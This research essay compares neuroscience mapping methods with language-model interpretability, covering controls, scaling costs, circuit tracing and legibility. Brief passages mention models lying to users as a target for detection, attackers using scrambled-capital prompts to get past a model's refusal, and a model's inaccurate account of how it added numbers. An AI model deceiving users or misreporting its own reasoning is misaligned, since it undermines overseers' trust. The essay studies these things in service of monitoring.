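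Feedback is at the other extreme. Alexandre Pouget, one of the IBL's founders, said in a press release from the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre that reward in particular "lit up the brain like a Christmas tree". But mice lick when they get water, and after a reward, activity in many regions rose and fell about ten times a second, in time with the licking. Much of the apparent reward signal may therefore reflect movement. Meshulam and colleagues suggest separating the two by stimulating the dopamine system without giving water, or by comparing the same licks when the mouse is thirsty and when it no longer is.

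### Expectation in a quarter of the brain

In a companion study, *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making*, Findling, Hubert and colleagues (2025) looked for the mouse's expectation about the next grating. In some theories, the brain combines expectation with evidence only at a late stage, just before it acts, while in others expectation influences every stage, including early vision. The researchers calculated the best possible estimate of which side was more likely, based on the gratings a mouse had seen so far, then tried to decode that estimate from brain activity before the next grating appeared.

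They succeeded in 73 of 242 regions, where chance would give about 12. These included the visual thalamus, primary visual cortex and motor regions. After the team added calcium imaging from six more mice and corrected for the number of regions tested, 58 remained. The true number may be higher, because detecting the signal took around ten recordings per region and the typical region had six.

A mouse that expects a grating on the left might lean or look that way, and its neurons might reflect only the posture. The team could decode expectation from video of the body in 38 percent of the sessions with usable video. But when it subtracted whatever the video could predict, neurons still carried information about the rest of the expectation. The same was true in the two early visual regions when it subtracted what eye position could predict. This is good evidence that the neurons reflect more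 than posture, although the cameras may have missed some movements.

The decoded expectation also predicted which way the mice turned when no grating was visible. The mice seemed to base this expectation on their last five or six choices rather than on where the gratings had appeared, so the signal is more than a memory of the latest trial.

Findling and colleagues also found that the signal in one region often helped predict the signal in another a moment later, and that these links formed loops between early and late regions. They take this as support for the theories in which expectation influences every stage. However, a third region that wasn't recorded at the time could produce the same pattern by driving the other two with different delays.

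### Information that a region has but may not use

A region can contain information about a choice because it helps make the choice, prepares the movement, or receives a copy of a decision made elsewhere. A decoder could succeed in all three cases.

Meshulam and colleagues measured choice signals before the wheel moved, so the signals are not sensations caused by turning it. Their single-neuron tests also controlled for the grating. From this they conclude that their data rule out a model in which only a limited set of brain systems produces the behaviour. This conclusion goes too far, because a few regions could make the decision and send copies of it to the rest.

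Experiments that switch regions off are a better test. Zatka-Haas, Steinmetz and colleagues (2021), in *Sensory coding and the causal impact of mouse cortex*, used a similar wheel task and found movement-related activity across the whole upper surface of the cortex. When they silenced patches of that surface with light, choices changed only for patches in the visual areas or one frontal area. *Mouse frontal cortex mediates additive multisensory decisions* describes a similar test at 52 sites, in which silencing visual, other sensory and frontal areas affected choices.

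Neither experiment settles how to interpret the IBL's map. Both covered only the upper surface of the cortex, but the map's strongest choice signals came from deeper regions, many of them in the hindbrain and midbrain. Silencing a region can also hide its role, because another region may take over.

Recordings from other tasks differ in how localized the signals are. *Localized and global representation of prior value, sensory evidence, and choice* (Ishizu, Nishimoto et al., 2024) reports that when mice judged the pitch of a tone, the sound could be decoded selectively from the auditory cortex and the choice from a motor area. *Brain-wide dynamics linking sensation to action during decision-making* (Khilkevich, Lohse et al., 2024) reports neurons that accumulate evidence in most brain areas, but only after the mice had learned the task. Where a signal appears may therefore depend on the task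 and the animal's training as well as on anatomy.

The IBL's founders planned from the start to follow the map with experiments that silence or activate neurons in selected areas. The obvious candidates are the hindbrain regions with strong choice signals. Researchers would have to silence them early in the trial and check that the mouse could still turn the wheel both ways. Otherwise, the silencing might only have blocked the movement.

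### Shared tests for language models

Every IBL laboratory recorded from one common site as well as its own share of the brain, so the group could measure the differences between laboratories before pooling the data. Interpretability teams rarely do anything similar, though it would take little effort. Each team could first explain the same behaviour of the same model on the same prompts, then move on to its own project. Because copies of a model are identical, any disagreement would come from the methods. Teams would probably disagree often, since Méloux and colleagues cite evidence that minor experimental choices can change which circuit researchers find.

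Pooled data can also outlast the project that produced it. *Brain-wide organization of intrinsic timescales at single-neuron resolution* uses IBL recordings from 115 mice to study how quickly activity fades in different regions. *Inpainting the Neural Picture* uses some IBL recordings to test whether a model can infer the activity of a region that a probe missed. In *Collaborate with the International Brain Laboratory*, Steinmetz says the IBL now offers outside groups free help with recordings and analysis.

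### What a random network can appear to know

Testing a million features for a link to deception at the usual 5 percent threshold should produce about 50,000 false positives. A stricter threshold helps, but not if every test makes the same wrong assumption.

Méloux and colleagues use BERT, an older language model, to demonstrate both problems. They gave its weights random values, so it had learned nothing, and showed it 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple probe could predict this better than chance. Correcting for the number of comparisons should remove the correlations. The probe's result is harder to remove, probably because a random network still passes on some information about which words a sentence contains, and the probe itself can learn that "awful" suggests a negative review.

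If a probe were right 85 percent of the time on the trained model and 75 percent on a copy with random weights, only the extra 10 points would be evidence that the model had learned something. Researchers can also randomise a single block of layers to test whether the result depends on that block, or probe a partly trained copy to see whether the result appeared early in training.

Beating a random network would still not show that the model uses the information. To test that, researchers have to remove the information and see whether the model's behaviour changes. As in the brain, no change in behaviour is an ambiguous result, because other pathways can compensate for what researchers removed.

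Slow drifts also occur in conversations. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026) reports that corrections familiar to climate scientists and economists have not spread to the evaluation of language models. One of them estimates how many independent observations a series is worth:

n_eff = n · (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

where n is the number of turns in the conversation and ρ is the correlation between one turn and the next. With 200 turns and a correlation of 0.8, the researcher has the equivalent of only about 22 independent observations.

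Suppose a feature gets stronger as conversations go on, and a model tends to lie to users towards the end. The feature will look like a deception detector. A researcher can check this by comparing the feature's activations in each conversation with the record of when the model lied in a different conversation of the same length. If they match as well as they do within the same conversation, the feature is probably tracking how long the conversation has lasted.

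## Can mapping keep pace with the systems being mapped?

Controls like these take time, and brain mappers have plenty of it. Mouse brains stay the same size, so every improvement in microscopes or software brings a complete map closer. But a company may replace a language model within months, often with a larger one. If mapping takes longer than that, researchers will be describing a model that few people still use.

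### From a worm to a cubic millimetre

| Year | Map | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Roundworm's nervous system | 302 |
| 2020 | Half of a female fly's brain | 25,000 |
| 2024 | Female fly's whole brain | 139,255 |
| 2025 | Cubic millimetre of mouse cortex | About 84,000, few with proofread axons |
| 2026 | Male fly's central nervous system | 166,700 |

Between 1986 and 2026, the number of neurons in the largest proofread map grew about 550-fold, doubling every 4.4 years on average. Since 2020 it has doubled about every 2.2 years. A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, 420 times as many as the male fly's nervous system. Even at the faster rate, researchers would not reach that number until about 2045, and a mouse neuron takes much longer to proofread than a fly neuron. Mapping a mouse brain sooner would require new methods.

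The next whole brain to be mapped will probably be a larval zebrafish's, and Januszewski and Jain describe a fully proofread map as upcoming. Schons reports in *Building Brains on a Computer* that researchers recorded 70,000 neurons in one larva before imaging its brain, and that the project has cost more than $10 million since 2019.

### Eight centuries on one microscope

Barsotti, Correia and Cardona (2021), in *Neural architectures in the light of comparative connectomics*, estimate imaging times from a published rate of 0.25 cubic millimetres in 151 days on one electron microscope:

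days = volume × 151 / 0.25

Marblestone and Payne's *Mapping the Brain for Alignment* puts the volume of a mouse brain at roughly 500 cubic millimetres. At the published imaging rate, one microscope would need 302,000 days, or about 827 years, to image it. A hundred microscopes would need just over eight years. The MICrONS project was slower, taking six months with five microscopes to image one cubic millimetre. At that speed, a whole mouse brain would take 1,250 microscope-years.

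In 2023 the Wellcome Trust published a plan for a mouse connectome. According to Schons's summary, the plan would use 20 microscopes for five years. That is only 100 microscope-years, so each microscope would have to be about eight times faster than the published rate. The images would fill about 500 petabytes.

Researchers can also choose a smaller brain. Barsotti and colleagues put the practical limit at about one cubic millimetre and suggest animals whose brains fit within it, such as newly hatched geckos and pygmy squid. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) reports that Davi Bock, whose laboratory took the images for FlyWire, now wants to run smaller, comparative projects for researchers who lack the equipment, instead of looking for another "Mount Everest" to map.

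### Why proofreading became the bottleneck

Laboratories can image faster by buying more microscopes. Tracing was slow when people did it by hand, but neural networks now do most of it. People still have to correct the networks' errors, because one false join can attach an entire axon to the wrong cell. The number of errors grows with the amount of tissue.

Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* estimates proofreading a whole mouse brain would take around 100,000 person-years with the technology of the time. The total seems to depend on how complete the axons have to be. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* reports that experts spent over 3.5 hours per neuron on a cubic millimetre of human cortex. At that rate, a mouse brain's 70 million neurons would take 136,000 person-years, which is close to Wellcome's estimate. Schons says a mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more,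 which fits the time MICrONS proofreaders spent on long axons. At 40 hours per neuron, the total would be about 1.6 million person-years.

Researchers are trying to reduce this work in two ways. One is PATHFINDER, a Google network trained on thousands of verified neurons to recognize plausible neuron shapes. When the tracing software proposes joining two fragments, PATHFINDER scores the resulting shape and rejects the join if the shape is implausible. Schons reports that this cuts human proofreading by a factor of about 80. Wellcome's estimate would then fall to 1,250 person-years and the higher estimate to about 19,000, compared with 44 for the male fly.

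The other approach makes neurons easier to tell apart in the first place. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) describes a method from the non-profit E11 Bio that gives each neuron a random combination of protein tags, which show up as different colours. With 18 tags there are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, combinations, which is far too few to give every mouse neuron its own, but enough that two neighbours would rarely share one. The researchers also swell the tissue with a polymer until an ordinary light microscope can resolve the synapses. Payne expects this to cost a tenth as much as electron microscopy.

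### What a mouse connectome might cost

| Estimate | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Wellcome's 2023 report, as given by Schons | $200–300 million for imaging, $7–21 billion for proofreading | Up to 17 years |
| Payne, 2024 | A hundredth of earlier estimates | Five years |
| Schons, 2026 | $100 million, or "low hundreds of millions" later in the same essay | About five years |
| Marblestone and Payne | Nearer to $30 million | "Near future" |

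Dividing Wellcome's proofreading bill by 80 gives about $90–260 million. Imaging at a tenth of the cost would add $20–30 million. Payne uses Wellcome's figures to put computer tracing at $800 million and hopes to make it 10 to 100 times cheaper, which would add $8–80 million. The total would be about $115–370 million, so Schons's "low hundreds of millions" looks reasonable if all the savings can be combined. Nobody has shown that they can. Google's researchers tested PATHFINDER on electron microscope images, but the cheaper imaging uses light. A price of $30 million would require almost no human proofreading. Payne also has a stake in the lower estimates because he is a developer of the method that is supposed to achieve them.

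Current projects are more modest. Google Research and its partners are mapping 2 to 3 percent of a mouse brain, around the hippocampus. Their project is one of 11 in BRAIN CONNECTS, a $150 million programme that the US National Institutes of Health launched in 2023. A funding notice listed by NJIT, a university in New Jersey, describes a ten-year programme whose first five years are for developing the technology. New applications are due in July 2026 and February 2027. In Britain, Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology* describes a 2024 award to map complete vertebrate brains, eventually including those of mice.

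If these plans slip by ten years, the mouse brain will not have changed. But Forrest Collman, who worked on MICrONS, told Zimmer (2025) that the human brain still seems out of range.

### Counting the neurons of a language model

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 14,336 MLP neurons each, or 458,752 in total. Choi and colleagues described all of them in 2024 at a computing cost of about $0.046 per neuron, or about $21,000 for the whole model.

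Larger models usually have many more neurons, most of them in the small MLPs called experts. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the dimensions of a Korean model with 688 billion parameters. It has 60 layers with 257 experts of 2,048 neurons each, plus one ordinary layer of 18,432 neurons:

60 × 257 × 2,048 + 18,432 ≈ 31.6 million

Each neuron has three vectors of 7,168 numbers, two for its input and one for its output. These vectors contain about 680 billion of the model's parameters, nearly all of them. A trillion-parameter model with the same proportions would have about 46 million neurons, a hundred times as many as Llama-3.1-8B.

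Researchers can already record activations from a trillion-parameter model. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how the company did this for Kimi K2 Thinking by modifying an inference server, the software that companies use to run large models quickly for many users. The server gains speed by mixing pieces of unrelated texts and splitting the model across eight processors, so an activation can easily end up attached to the wrong text. Goodfire's version copies each activation at a point where the eight processors have already merged their results. Separate processes then move the copies to disk and match them to their original texts without pausing the model.

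On ten machines with eight processors each, the system could record 3 billion tokens in about six hours, compared with nearly a week for a simpler method on the same hardware. The data covered the residual stream at a single layer and took up 33 terabytes. Recording 61 layers, the number in A.X K2, would take up about two petabytes, as much as the MICrONS images. The team trained an SAE on the data and used its features to steer the model's reasoning while it generated text.

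### When coverage falls

Suppose researchers can describe R units a day, a model stays in use for L days, and it has N units. By the time the model is retired, they will have described

coverage = min(1, RL / N)

The table uses an invented rate of 100,000 descriptions a day to show how this works.

| Model | N | L | R | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 458,752 | 180 | 100,000 | 100% |
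| Trillion-parameter model | 46 million | 180 | 100,000 | 39% |
| Successor, twice the size, half the lifetime | 92 million | 90 | 100,000 | 10% |
| The same successor, faster mapping | 92 million | 90 | 400,000 | 39% |

Coverage falls from one model to the next if N grows by a larger factor than R × L. For a mouse brain, N is fixed and L is effectively unlimited, so mapping at any steady rate will eventually cover the whole brain.

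The formula is lenient because it counts a map finished on the model's last day as a full success. Such a map would have covered only half of the units on average over the model's lifetime. Developers can raise that average by starting to map before release.

The time each model stays in use seems more likely to shrink than to grow. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of AI capability rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. The index doesn't measure time in use, but faster progress gives companies a reason to replace models sooner.

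For simple descriptions, though, money can solve the problem. At the price Choi and colleagues paid, describing all 46 million neurons would cost about $2.1 million, and agents can work on them in parallel. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) gives a much lower price for describing SAE features, $200 per million. Its method generates each description from 40 short examples, whereas Choi and colleagues produced 25 candidates per description and kept the best.

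Rare units are harder to cover. Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens through one model, and 15 percent of the features in a large SAE never activated. The problem is worse in models with many experts. A.X K2 sends each token to 8 of its 256 routed experts, so a typical expert processes one token in 32. Researchers would need 32 times as much text to collect as many examples for its neurons as for neurons that process every token. Even then, a unit that matters only in unusual situations might never activate.

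### Interactions grow faster than units

A list of descriptions of individual units does not explain how they work together. N units form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, which is about 105 billion for Llama-3.1-8B and a quadrillion for a model with 46 million neurons. A hundredfold increase in neurons therefore produces a ten-thousandfold increase in pairs. A program that tested a million pairs per second would take 29 hours for the first model and 34 years for the second. Testing groups of three would take far longer.

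Most pairs of neurons in a brain have no direct connection. The male fly's neurons could form about 14 billion pairs, but the map has only 125 million synaptic connections, so at least 99 percent of the pairs are unconnected. In a language model, every later layer has access to the residual stream, so researchers can't rule out pairs as easily and have to measure which ones matter.

One way to reduce the problem is to study only the neurons a model needs for a given token. In November 2026, inneratom-ai measured the share of neurons needed in 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. For each token, the team kept the most strongly activated neurons in each layer and set the rest to zero. It then looked for the smallest share it could keep without raising the model's prediction error by more than 2.9 percent.

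In the Gemma 3 family, this share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed still rose about twentyfold. All four families of dense (non-mixture-of-experts) models showed the same pattern.

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
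| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

As Gemma 3 models get larger, the number of pairs among the needed neurons rises from about 98 million to 41 billion. So although larger models are sparser in relative terms, there is much more to explain in a whole prediction.

This may overstate how hard it is to answer a narrower question. The test preserves nearly all of the model's predictions about ordinary text, while the subject-verb agreement that Arora and colleagues studied needed only about 200 neurons. The count also depends on how researchers choose the neurons. In the Qwen model that Goodfire studied, the share needed fell from about 18 percent to 12 percent when inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together. In every model family, the number needed grew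 more slowly than the parameter count. However, the largest model tested is still about 30 times smaller than Kimi K2, so this trend does not give a reliable figure for frontier models.

### Reusing an old map

Researchers would have much less to do if most of a map still applied to the next version. Suppose a successor also has 46 million neurons and stays in use for 90 days. At 100,000 descriptions a day, researchers starting from scratch would cover 20 percent of it. If 80 percent of the old descriptions still held, and researchers knew which ones had changed, they could cover nearly all of it.

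Some new models are probably similar enough to their predecessors for researchers to update an old map instead of starting over. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) lists four versions of Kimi, from K2 to K2.7, with a trillion parameters each, and DeepSeek's V3 and V3.2 both have 671 billion. Equal size makes it more likely that a company started from the old weights, but does not prove it. If the company did, researchers could run both versions on the same text and begin with the neurons whose activations changed most. They would also have to check how neurons affect the output, since later layers can use a neuron differently even when it responds to the same texts as before.

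In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after extra training on a narrow subject. The training shifted the models' activations strongly enough for researchers to identify the subject from the difference. A commercial update usually changes many things at once, so its traces may be much harder to read.

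Mapping work on one model does not carry over directly to a model with a new design. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) describes Kimi K3, which has 93 layers, most of which use a form of attention that compresses earlier text into a fixed-size summary. Its layers can also read the residual stream from earlier layers, so even the methods for tracing influence may need changing. Models are also getting larger. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, more than twice as many as V3.2. Fly researchers can match neurons between animals by shape and location, but a neuron's position within a layer can't be used to match it to a neuron in another model trained from scratch. Google DeepMind released a suite of interpretability tools for Gemma 2 in 2024 and a second suite in December 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025).

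### Faster mappers and models that stop growing

AI agents could raise R enormously, and they should improve along with the models they study. In connectomics, checking became the slowest step once software had sped up tracing, and the same might happen in interpretability. If agents described 46 million neurons and 5 percent of the descriptions were wrong, there would be 2.3 million errors. People could estimate the error rate quite well by checking 1,000 descriptions, but this would not tell them where the other errors were.

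N may also grow more slowly. Kimi, for example, stayed at a trillion parameters from K2 to K2.7. If models can become more capable without growing to match, mappers have a better chance of catching up. But the next new design may be much larger, as DeepSeek's V4-Pro was, and a more capable model of the same size may combine its neurons in more complicated ways.

Developers could also choose to make L longer. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that each company set limits based partly on how well its models predict text, and not cross a limit until it can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes work on shared measures but warns that using text prediction to set limits has drawbacks. That measure also does not account for reinforcement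 learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and act as assistants.

Such a commitment would delay the next model until researchers had done enough mapping. Coverage would be a poor test of that, because a company could buy a description of every neuron for a few million dollars. A better test would be whether researchers could predict the effects of switching neurons off, which is the strictest test for a parts list.

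## Does full access to an artificial network change the lessons?

Researchers can switch off any neuron in a language model and see the effect almost at once. Brain mappers can't do this with most of the neurons they trace, and many of their problems come from poor measurement. Someone who studies a model could therefore reject the comparison with neuroscience altogether. Full access has three main advantages:

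- Researchers have every weight and can record every unit. Nobody can record a whole nervous system, with all its axons and chemical messages, so neuroscientists have to generalise from a part, as Scientific American points out.
- They can remove, strengthen or replace any part without damaging its neighbours.
- They can repeat a run exactly. Olah's list of differences adds that the recordings have no noise and that artificial synapses do not tire.

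In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, Olah urges researchers to exploit advantages such as full access to a network "as ruthlessly as possible". If measurement were the only obstacle, complete data and standard methods should be enough to explain a system.

### A chip with nothing hidden

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested this on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) had already described imaginary neuroscientists studying a computer, but Jonas and Kording did the experiment. Jonas told Science News that they chose a microprocessor because "we understand it on every level" (*What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*).

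Another team had already mapped the chip much as researchers map brains. They dissolved the packaging in hot acid, photographed the silicon, and used software and human labelling to trace the connections between 3,510 transistors, which act as switches. The resulting simulation gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire.

Engineers explain the chip as a hierarchy. The chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and moves on to the next. Small stores called registers hold the numbers it is working on, and an arithmetic unit adds and subtracts them. That unit contains adders, which are built from logic gates, each made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the methods of neuroscience would lead towards this explanation.

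The simulator was too slow for anyone to play games on it, so the three behaviours studied were the chip starting up *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

### What the standard methods found

An algorithm that groups neurons by their connections sorted some of the transistors into types. One type stored information, two others mostly inverted signals, and another controlled the registers' access to a shared data line. These roles are real, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups do not explain how the chip carries out an instruction.

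Jonas and Kording then broke each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether the system still drew the first frame of each game. Breaking any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while 200 others stopped two and 186 stopped only one. Each of those 186 belongs to a simple component, such as an adder, that the other games presumably did not need before their first frame, so it would be misleading to call one a *Donkey Kong* transistor, as a neuroscientist might.

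The researchers next computed tuning curves, which show how a neuron's firing depends on a stimulus. They counted each switch from off to on as a spike and compared each transistor's spike rate with the brightness of the latest pixel. A few transistors were strongly tuned to certain brightness levels, but none of the five in the published examples is directly involved in setting brightness. Their activity probably changed with the stage of the game, as the picture did.

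Granger causality tests whether one region's past activity helps predict another's future activity. It correctly suggested that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations, but in *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

Dimensionality reduction compresses the activity of many units into a few shared patterns. Jonas and Kording looked for six, choosing W and H to minimise

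|X − WH|²

where X is the activity of every transistor over time, H contains the six patterns, and W gives the strength of each pattern in each transistor. Two patterns matched the two phases of the chip's clock, and one matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. The researchers recognised them by comparing the patterns with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew. Someone without that list would have had six unexplained curves.

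The wiring map made a perfect simulation possible, and the simulation can predict the effect of breaking any transistor. By the first two of Jain and Lichtman's benchmarks, anyone who can run it already understands the chip. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) argues for a stricter standard, in which a good account also preserves how a system computes its output. For example, the obvious method of splitting a signal of 1,024 samples into its frequencies takes about a million multiplications, while the fast Fourier transform gets the same answer with about 5,000. Breaking parts of two circuits that use these methods would reveal that they differ, but someone would still have to recognise the method each one uses.

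### Was the chip a fair test?

According to a Slashdot comment, the machine-learning specialist Gaël Varoquaux considered the 6502 chip about as different from a brain as it could be. A small team designed the chip over a few years, whereas brains evolved and language models learn from data. This should make the chip easier to understand in some ways, because it has clear modules and no randomness.

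However, the chip runs every game with the same circuits, and the instructions for each game sit in a separate memory, so the chip could never have a transistor for *Donkey Kong*. A language model's weights, by contrast, contain what it has learned, so it can have a neuron for Colorado. The failure of the lesion study is therefore weaker evidence about language models than it first seems.

The games were also a poor choice of behaviour, because each one uses many kinds of computation at once. Jonas and Kording accept that breaking transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. They used games because biologists can't make an animal perform only one kind of computation.

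Better hypotheses would probably have helped most. If the researchers had started from the idea that the chip contains adders, they could have searched for them. They concluded that neuroscientists would not understand a microprocessor with their current approaches, which leaves open whether other approaches would work. The study is good evidence against expecting general-purpose analysis to turn complete data into an explanation, but it does not show that investigating a specific question would have failed.

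Interventions were more informative in later work on the chip. According to *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series* (2022), disturbing transistor 452 affected most of the others, and the effects were closely related to the chip's functional areas. The effects also changed over time, which the researchers think is partly because the processor interacts with a separate graphics chip. Even without noise, an intervention at one moment can show only some of what a part does.

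*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) extends the argument to language models and warns that the problem grows with scale, from the chip's 3,510 transistors to the 175 billion parameters of GPT-3 (2020). That comparison exaggerates the gap, because parameters are more like connections than transistors. GPT-3 has about 4.7 million MLP neurons, or roughly 1,300 per transistor. The paper's main point, that researchers lack a theory of how structure produces function, does not depend on this ratio.

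### How researchers build an attribution graph

Language models allow a better test because researchers can choose one behaviour and trace how the model produces it. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to do this with an attribution graph.

They begin by training a replacement for the model's MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder. An SAE rewrites the activations at one point in a network, whereas a transcoder imitates the calculation that an MLP performs. Its features at layer k read the residual stream x and have activations

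a_k = JumpReLU(E_k x_k)

where E_k is a matrix that training adjusts and JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. Each feature can contribute to the output of its own layer and every later one, so the imitation of the MLP at layer m is

ŷ_m = D_1m a_1 + D_2m a_2 + … + D_mm a_m

where the matrices D turn features back into MLP outputs. Training rewards accurate imitation and few active features.

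The replacement is imperfect, so for each prompt the team adds error nodes, which supply whatever the features failed to reproduce. It also fixes the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, at the values from the original run. The direct effects between features are then linear. If a feature has activation a and its link to another feature has weight w, it contributes a × w to that feature's input. The numbers below are invented, but they show how the contributions to a feature for saying "Austin" might add up:

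| Source | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas features | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Features for saying a capital | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Error nodes | – | – | 0.8 |
| Total | | | 4.0 |

Here researchers could explain 80 percent of the input. The rest comes from error nodes, which nobody can interpret.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so the team prunes the graph. It measures each node's influence on the output along every path using

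B = A + A² + A³ + …

where A contains the sizes of the direct effects, scaled so that each node's inputs add up to 1. A² covers paths with two steps, A³ those with three, and so on. Removing the least influential nodes typically makes the graph ten times smaller and reduces the behaviour it explains by 20 percent. Researchers then group related features by hand and test the resulting story on the original model.

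In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones in the question about Dallas, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a direct path from Dallas to Austin alongside the one through Texas, so the model was both reasoning in two steps and using a shortcut.

When the model adds 36 and 59, one set of features estimates the answer and another works out its last digit. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98. When the model was asked how it did the sum, its reply described carrying the 1, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025).

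The team could check what each feature did on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Jonas and Kording never had such a well-defined task. Even so, the team mislabelled some features when it relied on examples of text alone. For example, it labelled one feature as being for any sum ending in 5, when the feature was for adding 6 and 9.

### What the graphs left out

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are successes. Anthropic reported that understanding a graph took a few hours of human work, even for a prompt with only tens of words. If failures take as long as successes, at three hours per prompt each satisfying explanation would take about 12 hours.

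Ameisen and colleagues also tested how well the replacement worked on its own in a small 18-layer model. Without error nodes, its most likely next token matched the original model's on only half of the test prompts. They describe several kinds of gap in the graphs:

| Gap | Example |
|---|---|
| Attention | After "Aunt Sally" and a second "Aunt", the graph shows the model copying "Sally" but not why it looked back at that word |
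| Errors in the replacement | For a malware request in scrambled capitals, error nodes hid the origin of the refusal |
| Inactive features | A model may answer because something suppressed its "can't answer" features, which the graph leaves out by default |
| Overly narrow features | Across twelve prompts that the model completed with "during", no single feature was active every time |
| A different mechanism | The replacement can skip a chain of features in which Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce each other |

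These gaps all arose when researchers simplified the network into parts that people could follow, not because they lacked a weight or an activation. The malware example matters most for safety, because attackers use unusual prompts, on which the replacement is likely to be least accurate.

### Progress since 2025

The figure of a quarter describes one method on one model, and researchers have since improved the tools. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) let outsiders produce graphs for open-weight models. Arora and colleagues then traced circuits using the MLP neurons themselves, so they didn't need to train a replacement and their circuits have no error nodes. Their scoring method needs one backward pass, compared with ten in their version of the older method. But they also hold attention fixed, so their circuits still don't explain why the model attends to one word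 and not another.

Full access also does not prevent the mistake that Jonas and Kording made on purpose with tuning curves. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, asked a model what colour grass is and found two features that both seemed to stand for green. Suppressing one changed the answer to red, but suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature turned out to concern programmers' colour codes. When the model was asked about the code for green, suppressing this feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

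The team then gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of similar features and asked it to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to affect the answer. A perfect ranking scores 0 and random guessing averages 0.5. With only the texts that activated each feature, Claude scored 0.457. Adding the words that each feature promotes and the later features it connects to improved this to 0.355. Connections help, but researchers still have to intervene to find out which feature matters.

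### Which lessons carry over

| Lesson from neuroscience | Main cause | Does it apply to a language model? |
|---|---|---|
| A wiring map without synaptic strengths fits many patterns of activity | Measurement | No, researchers have the weights |
| Noise and untraced axons hide real connections | Measurement | No |
| Results from one animal may not hold in another | Measurement and real differences | Not between copies, but yes between models |
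| A unit can respond to something without affecting the behaviour | Explanation | Yes |
| Removing a part can show that it is needed without showing what it does | Explanation | Yes |
| Complete data do not reveal which level of description matters | Explanation | Yes |
| Chance and slow trends can imitate a finding | Statistics | Yes, so researchers still need null comparisons |

Some sampling problems also remain, because researchers can record every neuron on a given prompt but can't try every prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens, so any survey could miss a dangerous response. More recordings would help, but a search guided by a hypothesis about the danger would probably help more.

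Findings about one model also have to be tested on others. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) studied attention heads (the separate units within the attention part of each layer) that attend mainly to the previous token. Trott compared nine training runs with different random starts at each of four model sizes. This kind of attention usually emerged after about 2 billion tokens of training, but the heads' positions varied more than the timing. A claim that models develop such a head is therefore more likely to hold for other models than a claim about where it is. Trott measured only which tokens the heads attended to, so their function still needs testing.

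### Changing the network to suit the reader

Brain mappers can label neurons to make them easier to trace, but they can't ask a brain to grow simpler circuits. A developer can train a model to be easier to read. Arora and colleagues cite work by Gao and colleagues that trains models directly to have sparse circuits. In simplified form, a developer could minimise

prediction error + λ × number of connections

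where λ sets the price of each connection. If a neuron reads 40 numbers instead of 4,096, a person can check all of its inputs.

Making a model more legible may make it less capable, or require a larger model that costs more to train. Cammarata's retrained image model suggests that some improvements in legibility involve little loss, but it doesn't show how much a frontier language model would lose.

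Studying a readable model also reveals only how that model works. A company that studied one model and sold another would have to establish that both worked the same way, and the fly vision networks show that networks can perform equally well but work differently inside. Rewarding readability could also backfire, because training might produce neurons that are easy to describe while important calculations moved into attention or combinations of neurons.

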